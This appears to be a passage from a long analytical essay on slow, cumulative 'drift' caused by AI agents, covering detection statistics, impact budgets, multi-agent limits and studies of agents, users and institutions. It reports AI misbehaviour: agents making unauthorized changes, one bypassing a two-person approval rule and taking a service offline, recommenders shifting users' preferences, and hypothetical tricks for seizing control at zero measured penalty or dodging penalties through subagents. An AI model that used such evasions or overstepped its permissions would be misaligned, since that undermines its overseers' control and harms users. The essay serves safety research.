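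The same chart is nearly useless when applied to the effect of each action separately. By David Siegmund's standard approximation, it gives an alarm about every 940 readings if the actions are harmless and about every 860 if each one causes a loss of 0.01 units. If the inspector retunes it by setting k to 0.005 and h to about 400, it gives one false alarm in a million readings but takes about 60,000 actions to detect the loss. Most of the improvement therefore comes from measuring the accumulated level rather than from the chart.

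A CUSUM chart also has a tolerance, because the sum tends not to grow while X stays less than k below the expected level. This tolerance applies to the level rather than to each step, so it doesn't compound. An AI that keeps the water 0.4 units too low leaves the town 0.4 units short, however long it runs.

But the expected level has to stay fixed. If the operator compares each reading with the average of the previous 20, the gap settles at about a tenth of a unit, no matter how far the water falls. The chart will signal an alarm somewhat more often than it should, but the operator could easily attribute that to noise. Updating the expected level from recent data is sensible when seasons or equipment change, but it also makes the losses the AI has already caused part of the standard for judging later ones.

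### Four ways to limit the total

The AI that signed contracts to supply other towns is a good case for testing possible remedies. It passed the stepwise test every year, but after six years the level had fallen from 100 to 83. Without the AI, it would have fallen to 88.

| Remedy | Result for the contracts | Drift it catches | Drift it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget on the running total of yearly effects | Passes, with a total of +5 | Many small direct losses | Damage through worse defaults, unmeasured losses |
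| Fixed historical reference | Fails by 17 | Any net fall, whatever the cause | Losses that a natural rise conceals |
| Periodic audit against inaction | Fails by 5 | The AI's own net effect, direct or delayed | Losses smaller than the error in the forecast |
| Rule on whole policies | Fails by 5 before the AI signs, with a six-year forecast | Repeated acts and delayed effects, in advance | Effects beyond the forecast, drift across updates |

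In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner (2018) proposed a budget of the first kind for an early version of attainable utility preservation. The agent may use up N units of impact, where one unit is the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip. Turner added the penalties for past actions to those for planned ones, so that an agent could not avoid the limit by replanning. Suppose an agent expects each press of a button to be worth 0.5 points and to incur a penalty of 0.1. It will never plan to press more than five times. But if penalties count only against future plans, an agent that keeps being unlucky can make a new plan after every press and go on pressing indefinitely.

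This agent can't earn more room by behaving well, unlike a learner that builds up slack by copying a trusted policy. The total adds up absolute changes, so later actions can't lower it. This removes the incentive to offset earlier changes, but repairs use up the budget too. The total resets at the end of each epoch, for which Turner suggested a period such as 100 years, so an agent that outlasts the epoch gets a new budget.

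A budget can only add up what the penalty measures at each step. A commenter on Turner's post described an agent that could seize control in 100 steps. It first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it pauses at least once during those steps. Pausing now delays the agent by one step, but so does carrying on, because the agent must either pause later or be delayed by the device. At every point, acting and doing nothing leave the agent equally far from control, so the penalty is zero. The agent seizes control after about 101 steps, and the running total for those steps is zero.

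To defend against such tricks, Turner suggested penalizing any action that doesn't bring the agent's assigned goal closer than doing nothing would. This penalty would probably catch an agent building the device. Turner also expected such an agent to avoid conduct that might lead people to shut it down, so it would do small bad things only if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. Drift too small for the gauge to measure is this kind of damage.

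A fixed historical reference needs no forecast and can't drift downwards. It caught the contracts, but it also counted against the AI 12 units that the town would have lost anyway, which gives the AI a reason to close the farmers' wells. It can also miss losses that the AI causes. If ten wet years would have raised the aquifer from 100 to 120 and the AI's actions keep it at 100, the comparison shows no loss.

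By periodically comparing results with the inaction baseline, an auditor can separate the AI's effect from the weather's, as far as she can forecast what would have happened without the AI's actions. Suppose the town loses 0.2 units a year because of the AI, and the forecast has an error of 1 unit. If that error stays the same size, the auditor can detect the loss with the earlier test after about 13 years. If each year adds a new error of 1 unit that persists, she needs about 155 years. It may be better to leave a few similar wells, chosen at random, under the engineer's control and compare them with the AI's wells over time. This works only if the AI's wells don't lower the water level in the engineer's.

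The auditor also must not start each forecast from the present state. If she tolerates up to 2 units at every audit and then starts again from the level she finds, the AI can take another 2 units before the next audit.

A designer can build this comparison into the reward. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty that has the same form as Ng and colleagues' shaping bonus and uses distance from the baseline as the potential. Because the penalties telescope, the agent can't reduce the total by splitting a large change into small ones. But discounting still shrinks the penalty for slow damage. With γ at 0.99, a loss that takes 1,000 steps to build up is penalized at 0.004 percent of its size.

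A rule on policies applies to what would happen if the AI did the same thing whenever similar circumstances arose. It would prohibit "take 0.1 percent every hour" from the start, without anyone having to detect the first loss. It comes closest to covering the self-torturer's whole series of steps instead of just his next one. But the forecast has to extend far enough ahead, and delayed effects cause the same difficulty for the stepwise baseline.

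Performance can also decline gradually through updates. Suppose the council approves each new version of the AI if it performs no more than 1 percent worse than the version before. After 100 versions, performance may have dropped by 63 percent. The council can prevent this by comparing every version with the original policy, though that comparison becomes less informative as the town changes.

These remedies fail in different cases, so a council would benefit from combining at least two. A rule on policies could screen plans before the AI acts, and an occasional audit against a fixed starting point could catch what the forecasts missed. A running budget is easy to add where the council can measure the losses directly.

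### Many AIs, each within the rule

Drift is easier to criticize when one agent is responsible for the whole series of actions. Spiekermann makes this point about carbon emissions. A short pleasure drive may have no perceptible effect, but a critic can still object to everything the driver emits in a year. The harmless torturers each press the button only once, so none of them has a larger pattern of conduct to criticize.

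Suppose 1,000 AIs share the aquifer and each lowers it by 0.01 units a year. Each takes 0.01 percent of the water, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 percent, but together they lower the aquifer by 10 units a year. This loss is obvious from the gauge, yet an inspector would need about 62,000 separate measurements to establish that one particular AI was contributing to it. Some researchers fear that people could similarly lose influence over their institutions through many small handovers, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

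An audit that compares outcomes with those of inaction doesn't solve this if it examines one AI at a time. Parfit points out that when one person asks what she should do, other people's acts are part of the circumstances, but when a group asks what it should do, its members' acts are not. Similarly, the inaction baseline for one AI is a world in which the other 999 keep pumping.

When harm begins only past a threshold, each AI may be able to say truthfully that its own action made no difference. Suppose 30 AIs each draw one unit from an aquifer of 100, and seawater enters if the level falls below 80. The level drops to 70 and the water is ruined. If any one AI had drawn nothing, the level would have dropped to 71 and the water would still have been ruined. Parfit calls this a flat valley because nobody can reach higher ground (a better outcome) alone, although several people could together.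 He argues that each person should still aim for the better outcome if doing so requires no sacrifice and there is the slightest chance that enough others will do the same. But giving up water is a sacrifice, and an AI that is certain the others will carry on has no reason of this kind to stop.

Spiekermann's solution has the same gap. He considers the smallest groups of acts that the victim would notice together, and counts an act as harmful if it belongs to such a group and the other acts in the group are still undecided. Once 999 torturers have pressed their buttons, he thinks the last may press hers, because her choice can no longer combine with the others' to make a perceptible difference. That may be right about a single latecomer, but it seems risky as a rule for AIs, because each AI could treat the others' choices as settled and they could all be wrong. Parfit's later view avoids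 this problem when harm rises with every press, because it counts each press as harmful for its own small effect, whatever the others do.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognized that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they described as a patch and not a general solution. The patch may stop AIs from deliberately combining their efforts, but it is less clear that it prevents their effects from adding up by accident. They also use indifference to produce a large impact deliberately. In their example, two AIs must aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Each is required to have a low impact only if the other is switched off. The laser would miss without the second coordinate, so each AI is free to supply its own. With both switched on, the laser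 hits. If 1,000 pumping AIs each assumed that the other 999 were off, they could drain the aquifer in the same way.

An AI can also create the other agents itself. Naiff and Goel report a result by Armstrong about penalties that depend on the agent's own abilities. Creating subagents can get around a penalty for gaining abilities, because the subagents' abilities don't count as the agent's own, but it doesn't get around a penalty for losing them. The workaround requires that the original agent not control the subagent, because the subagent's actions would then count as the agent's own.

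A council that wants to limit the total has to set one limit for all the AIs and then divide it. The simplest way is to give each AI an equal share, so if the town can spare 5 units a year, each of 1,000 AIs may take 0.005 units. But then anyone who starts a second copy of an AI gets a second share. The council would do better to give the shares to the people or companies that run the AIs and let them divide their shares among any number of copies.

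Equal shares also ignore how useful the water is to each user. The council could issue permits for 5 units and let the operators trade them, as governments do with some kinds of pollution. The water then goes to whoever will pay most for it, while the total stays fixed. Trading could concentrate all the pumping at one end of the aquifer, though, so the council might need separate limits for each well. A shared account in which AIs reserve water before they pump would also keep to the total, but if reservations are first-come, first-served, each AI has a reason to reserve as much as it can as early as possible.

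Deciding how to divide blame after the damage is done raises different questions. Suppose three AIs draw 15, 11 and 4 units from the full aquifer, and seawater again enters if the level falls below 80.

| Way of dividing the damage | AI that drew 15 | AI that drew 11 | AI that drew 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the water have been safe without it? | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| In proportion to water drawn | 50% | 37% | 13% |
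| Shapley value | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The shares in the first row add up to twice the damage, and in the case of the 30 AIs the same test assigns no damage to anyone. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, assigns each AI the average damage its arrival adds across every possible order of arrival. The shares always add up to 100 percent, and each of the 30 AIs would bear one thirtieth. But the AI that drew 4 units has a share of zero, because the other two were enough to ruin the water without it and neither could have done so with its help alone. Dividing the damage in proportion to use is cruder, but each AI can work out its share in advance without knowing what the others will do, so it seems the better basis for a limit.

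With a charge for use, the council also doesn't need to detect each AI's effect on the gauge. Spiekermann distinguishes the voltage, which instruments can measure exactly, from the pain, which feels the same to the victim from one step to the next. Similarly, the council can meter each AI's pump to the litre. No such meter exists for a community's well-being or people's trust in a court. For things like these, the council would have to limit how many AIs operate or what they may do, and judge the effects only by the total.

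## Evidence of drift in AI agents, their users and institutions

Researchers have measured many of the things AI agents do wrong within a single task, but very little of what changes slowly over hundreds of tasks. A side effect is an unwanted change that one action causes, so someone who knows what the agent was allowed to do can find it by checking that action. Drift passes this check every time and shows up only in repeated measurements over a long period. Most published figures about AI agents come from checks of single actions.

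### Unrequested changes in office work

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (October 2026) introduces SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The requests are all harmless, but the setting makes it easy for an agent to do more than it was asked. For example, a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the company also has an internal ticket about the same outage. If the agent also comments on the ticket, the comment is a side effect because nobody asked for it.

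For each task, the researchers listed in advance which changes the user had authorized. A program judges the outcome without using a language model. It takes the agent's successful actions from the log and repeats them on a copy of the starting state. It then checks separately whether the result meets the user's goal and whether the agent changed anything not on the list, apart from a few bookkeeping entries.

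Eleven models attempted every task once, for 2,211 runs of at most 16 steps each. They met the goal in 89.2 percent of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2 percent. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8 percent included an unauthorized change. The share of runs with unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. A model's success rate was a poor predictor of how often it made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each completed about 88 percent of the tasks, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5 percent of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9 percent. All eleven models are older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

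Much of the 12.8 percent figure comes from 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous, for instance because two emails fitted the description, and the agent should have asked which one the user meant. The agents acted without asking in 38.8 percent of runs on these tasks, although they had been instructed to ask. The program counted every run on these tasks as a success because they had no goal that an agent could fail to meet. Without them, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The published rates also imply that about 145 runs on unambiguous tasks included an unauthorized change, and that the agent failed the task in most of these runs (about 85).

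The results also depend on which changes the researchers counted. Three outside annotators agreed with the program on 72 of the 78 changes that drew a clear majority among them, but other changes remained contested. If only changes visible outside the workplace count, the overall rate falls by half, to 7.6 percent. In a smaller test, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but it also lowered their task completion rates by 13 to 17 percentage points.

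SABENCH in effect tests a hard constraint, "change nothing outside this list", with the starting state as the baseline. That baseline works well here because nobody else changes the mailbox during a run. The measurement is easy because the researchers wrote the list, but in a real office someone would have to write one for every request.

None of this is evidence of drift. Each run begins with a fresh mailbox, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent oversteps more often in its sixth month than in its first. Unauthorized changes would still accumulate at a constant error rate. SABENCH found a rate of 8.4 percent on unambiguous tasks, which would mean 84 tasks with an unauthorized change in every 1,000, but a check on each action could catch all 84. A test for drift would have to give the agent one task after another for months in the same mailbox, without resetting it.

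### Agents that change over weeks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, looked for slower failures among reported incidents. They sorted 695 cases from two public databases, using records up to June 2026, into 12 kinds of failure, and a case could belong to more than one kind. They classified 56 cases, or 8 percent, as "accumulated behavioral drift", in which repeated interaction moves an agent away from its role or from what its user wants. A person was involved at each step in 43 of these cases, and the agent did most of the work alone in the other 13.

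In one of the 13, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers kept talking it into discounts and free goods. It eventually set its prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke. Tay, a much older Microsoft chatbot, adapted to abusive messages from users and began posting racist abuse within sixteen hours of its release.

These are counts of reported incidents, and the researchers warn that the counts don't show how common each failure is. They also checked a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found that 23 belonged in the collection, which suggests that they missed about 230 in total. A larger problem is that an incident reaches such a database only if somebody notices it, so unnoticed drift will be missing however carefully researchers search.

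Some of the 56 cases are also easier to detect than drift in the strict sense. Tay's posts were individually offensive, so a filter on each post could have stopped them. The vending business is a better example of drift, since a single discount is normal for a shop. A directional constraint on the business would have had to compare the value of its cash and stock with their value on the opening day, which any shop can do.

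Changes in an agent's manner or goals are harder to quantify, but a developer could give the agent the same test requests every week and compare its answers with those from the first week. The tested copy would need to include everything the agent has remembered from its users. These changes often come from what the agent remembers, so a fresh copy could pass even if the agent in use had changed completely.

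Permissions can also accumulate. Wang and colleagues found 44 cases in which access or authority granted for one purpose carried over into others. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. It bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Here, X could be the number of systems the agent can change but isn't needed in, which a company could count from its own access records.

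### Rules that weaken as agents pass them on

An agent can also drift because its copy of the rule has changed. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. They discuss groups of language-model agents that divide up a task, summarize their progress and hand work to one another. A user might say that no agent may delete files outside the login module. One agent summarizes this as "clean up irrelevant files", and the next deletes a test that the user needed. Each agent has followed the instructions it received. In the same way, permission to read a settings file can turn into permission to edit it.

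The May 2026 paper is mainly an argument for storing rules outside the agents' conversation. Each rule would become a signed record with a version number and a stated scope, and a program would check every critical action against the current record before allowing it. Agents would no longer have to remember the rules correctly.

The paper measures leaks, not change over time. The researchers took 4,979 existing records of agents handling private data in health care, finance, law and business. Private information leaked into the final answer in 27.2 percent of them, into messages between agents in 68.8 percent, and into shared memory in 46.7 percent. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks there to 2.9 percent but left the other two figures unchanged. When the filter also covered messages and memory, only 5.7 percent of the records contained any leak. This is good evidence that checking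 the final answer isn't enough, but it doesn't show that a rule protects less after the tenth handover than after the first. The researchers also applied the filters to old records, so the results can't show how working agents would have responded.

Constraint drift should be one of the easier kinds of drift to measure. At each handover, a researcher could ask a fixed set of questions about the next agent's instructions, such as whether they allow it to delete a certain file or send code outside the company. X would be the share of answers that match the user's original rule. As with successive versions of an AI, each version has to be compared with the original, not just the previous handover, because a clause with a 95 percent chance of surviving each handover has only a 60 percent chance of surviving ten. Li and colleagues call for tests that follow rules through a whole task, and note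 that current software for running agents makes the necessary records hard to obtain.

### When the standard itself moves

In the cases so far, the agent's behavior or instructions changed while the measure kept its meaning. If X is how satisfied people are, an AI can also change how they judge. Suppose the town's residents give each unit of spring flow a value of 3 and each unit of cheaper water a value of 1. The AI can give up one unit of spring flow to gain two units of cheaper water. Residents would count this trade as a loss of 1, so the rule "do not lower satisfaction" forbids it. If the AI first persuades them that a unit of spring flow is worth only 1, they count the same trade as a gain of 1. After five such trades, residents are 5 points better off by their new standard and 5 points worse off by their old one. Once their standard has changed, gains in satisfaction no longer add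 up to an improvement over the whole period.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this problem in systems that choose what people see online. Some preferences are easier to serve than others, so a system that aims for long-term engagement may gain by moving users towards the easier ones. To judge such changes, the researchers needed a baseline for how preferences would have developed anyway. The ideal comparison was with someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. Since nobody can do that, the researchers used how preferences develop when a system recommends items at random, and called these changes natural preference shifts.

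An experiment tested the idea on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users near two points on the circle chose more predictably, so they were easier to keep engaged. One kind of recommender looked only one step ahead, while the other planned for the long term. The penalized versions also received credit for recommending items that users would have liked under their initial and natural preferences. The table gives the average total value of the items that users chose in each run, judged in three ways.

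| Recommender | By users' current preferences | By their initial preferences | By their natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty scored highest on users' current preferences and lowest on their initial and natural preferences. It had moved nearly all users to the same part of the circle. A company that measured only engagement would have considered it the best of the four. The penalized long-term version scored much better on initial and natural preferences, as expected, because the researchers had trained it on those same scores. Engagement fell by almost 30 percent, though the researchers describe the loss as slight.

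In practice, a designer can't observe users' preferences directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to infer preferences and predict their changes from records of what the simulated users had seen and chosen. When they trained long-term recommenders on this network, the sum of the three true scores was 15.5 with the penalty and 3.4 without it. An auditor relying on the network would have correctly identified the worse recommender but underestimated the damage, because the network estimated the unpenalized recommender's score at 7.2, about twice the true figure.

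The main limitation is that the researchers simulated the users and deliberately built an environment that rewarded manipulation. The baseline is also debatable, because a random feed influences users too. In the simulation, it moved them in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. A real company could give a random feed to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compare them with everyone else, but it would have to infer users' preferences from their clicks alone.

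### Which version of a person should decide

Even with a better estimate of a person's preferences, we would still have to decide which of her standards to use when she changes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes this choice. In its model, each action can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Her reward function in state θ is R_θ, so the same event can be good by her standard in one state and bad by her standard in another. An AI influences her if the probabilities of her future cognitive states differ from what they would be if the AI did nothing.

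In one example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. At first he rates seeing one at −100, but the first one makes him a believer, and believers rate seeing one at +100. If the AI shows him three in a row, the ratings he gives at the time add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. By his original standard, the total is −300. In another example, adapted from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it.

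Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in such situations. The five in the table differ mainly in whose judgment counts.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The AI gains by turning the man into a believer |
| The person's at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so a single step is enough to make manipulation pay |
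| The person's at the start | The AI preserves early mistakes, or pushes the would-be poet into a life he will dislike |
| The one she would have had without the AI | The AI ignores any improvement in her judgment that it could bring about |
| Every one that the AI could lead her to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The third and fourth rows apply the starting-state and inaction baselines to a person's values. Neither reliably prevents those values from changing. An AI that serves the would-be poet's initial ambition turns him into someone who no longer has it. The last row is a Pareto test across different versions of the same person, each of whom must find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. It permits influence that all of them welcome, such as good teaching. But the test becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, because an AI that can persuade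 people of almost anything can create many possible versions of them, and each has a veto.

Shortening the AI's planning horizon helps only sometimes. It may remove the incentive to convert the man, because the first recommendation loses the AI more than it gains. But a system that plans only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases a user immediately and lowers her trust later. A system with a longer horizon can take that loss of trust into account.

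Applying a directional constraint on influence would require measuring what people want, and even asking them may change it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research showing that people partly form their preferences while answering. For example, people look more favorably on a medical treatment when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. Kanwal and Tran argue that designers should govern how AI systems change people's preferences over time, rather than treat those preferences as a fixed target. They do not measure what effects AI has had on people. The influence of asking is less of a problem when comparing people with and without the AI, because a survey can ask both groups the same question in the same words.

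### Following people who use assistants

A few studies have made such comparisons with real users of AI assistants. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, October 2026) summarizes two of them. In a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people repeatedly used a sycophantic AI (one that agrees with its users too readily) for three weeks, which affected how they sought advice and how satisfied they were with their interactions with other people. In 2025, Fang and colleagues assigned people to different types of chatbot conversation for four weeks. According to the updated report, the assigned type made no significant difference to the outcomes. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because they chose how much to use it, the study can't show that the chatbot was the cause.

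Three weeks is long enough to show that an assistant can change people, but too short for a slow trend to produce much change. Suppose an assistant shifts some attitude by a hundredth of a standard deviation each week. With the aquifer inspector's test, an experiment would need about 7,700 people in each of two groups to detect the shift after four weeks, but only about 46 in each group after a year. Longer studies need far fewer people, provided that the effect keeps growing, enough participants stay, and the comparison group doesn't start using the same assistant elsewhere.

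Li and colleagues invented an example to explain a risk that an ordinary safety check would miss. A user keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges her distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, however, the assistant learns which explanations she accepts and offers more of the same, and she finds it harder to consider alternatives. Li and colleagues don't claim that this happens in every system. If a real user did become isolated, it would also be hard to tell whether the assistant caused this, whether she turned to it because she was already isolated, or both.

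To catch the change, a constraint would have to measure something in the user's life, such as how often she asks friends for advice, and compare her with similar people who don't use the assistant. The company that runs the assistant can see her conversations with it but not her friendships, and researchers who ask about her friendships need the company's cooperation to see the conversations. A system that recorded both for everyone would be intrusive, and Li and colleagues warn that concern for long-term safety must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance.

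Averages can also mislead. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents that linked social media use to feeling better for some, feeling worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. A rule about average well-being could miss those who felt worse. As in the drug trials, no experiment can show how each of them would have fared otherwise.

### The slow loss of human influence

The main work on institutions so far consists of arguments about the future. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI tried to seize it. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also steer these institutions deliberately,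 for example by voting, but votes are effective partly because the state depends on people. If AI systems take over the work, people lose some of both kinds of influence.

The researchers compare the result to a state funded by oil revenue, which depends less on taxes from its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Competition would push each company and country to hand over more decisions to AI, since those that kept people in charge would be slower and more expensive.

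Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on institutions to restrain one another may only move the problem. If AI takes most jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI profits and share out the money, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

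People could lose this influence without any measure of their welfare falling. In the milder version of the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, people grow richer each year through investments or government payments while their share of economic power shrinks. If X is each person's income, every year is a Pareto improvement, so the constraint would have to be based on a measure of influence itself. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of national income, the share of major business decisions that AI systems make, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Some of these are easy to measure. Labor's share of income in the United States has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, so a fall to 40 percent would be obvious. But the same fall could leave people with a great deal of power or very little, depending on who owned the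 machines and whether voters could still change the law.

The paper acknowledges that many of these systems have no outside reference point. A town can leave a few wells under the engineer's control for comparison, but there is no second world economy without AI. Comparing countries would help only a little, since those that avoid AI would still have to compete with those that use it. The paper therefore describes a possible course of events and suggests how to watch for it. It doesn't measure a decline that has already happened, and the one long data series it cites on the role of human work is flat.

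Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis ends more abruptly. She expects smaller harms from AI to weaken economic and political systems until a triggering event makes them collapse permanently. Her scenario combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. Here, society's resilience, its ability to recover from a shock, must not fall. Resilience is harder to monitor than the labor share, because a weakened system may work normally until the shock comes. Regulators could run exercises, as they do to test whether banks would survive a recession, but an exercise covers only the shocks its designers thought to include.

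In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that both accounts leave out how people would respond. In these accounts, each loss makes the next one more likely, and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He argues that real societies also produce feedback in the other direction, because people interpret what is happening, organize and fight back, and may do so before the losses arrive. If enough customers believe that a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can ruin it even if it was sound. In the same way, the expectation of very powerful AI could cause political upheaval before anyone builds it, which he calls a "social singularity". On this view, slow decline is only one of many possible paths, and some of the others involve violent conflict.

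The criticism of the forecasts is fair, but it understates how much the other side considered. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they give reasons to doubt it. The two sides disagree about how strong the resistance would be, and neither has data on that. Jedlička relies on historical comparisons, which he offers as illustrations, not predictions. His argument does suggest that a forecast of society without AI would be even less reliable than it seems, because people are already reacting to what they expect AI to do. That makes the inaction baseline harder to use.

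Turner, who developed attainable utility preservation, once listed reasons why work on impact measures might achieve little, each of which he either agreed with or thought an intelligent critic could reasonably raise. One was that it isn't clear how limiting impact would prevent a gradual slide. He was drawing on Paul Christiano, who expects people to need AI's help to negotiate agreements, improve institutions and manage a world that is changing ever faster. All of that has a large impact, and Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes would have a larger one.

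His question is a serious problem for penalties on any change, since they would discourage the repair of an institution as much as its decay. It is less of a problem for a constraint that specifies what must not fall, such as the share of important government decisions that citizens can still reverse. But someone would have to decide which decisions are important and find out whether citizens could reverse them in practice, not just in law.
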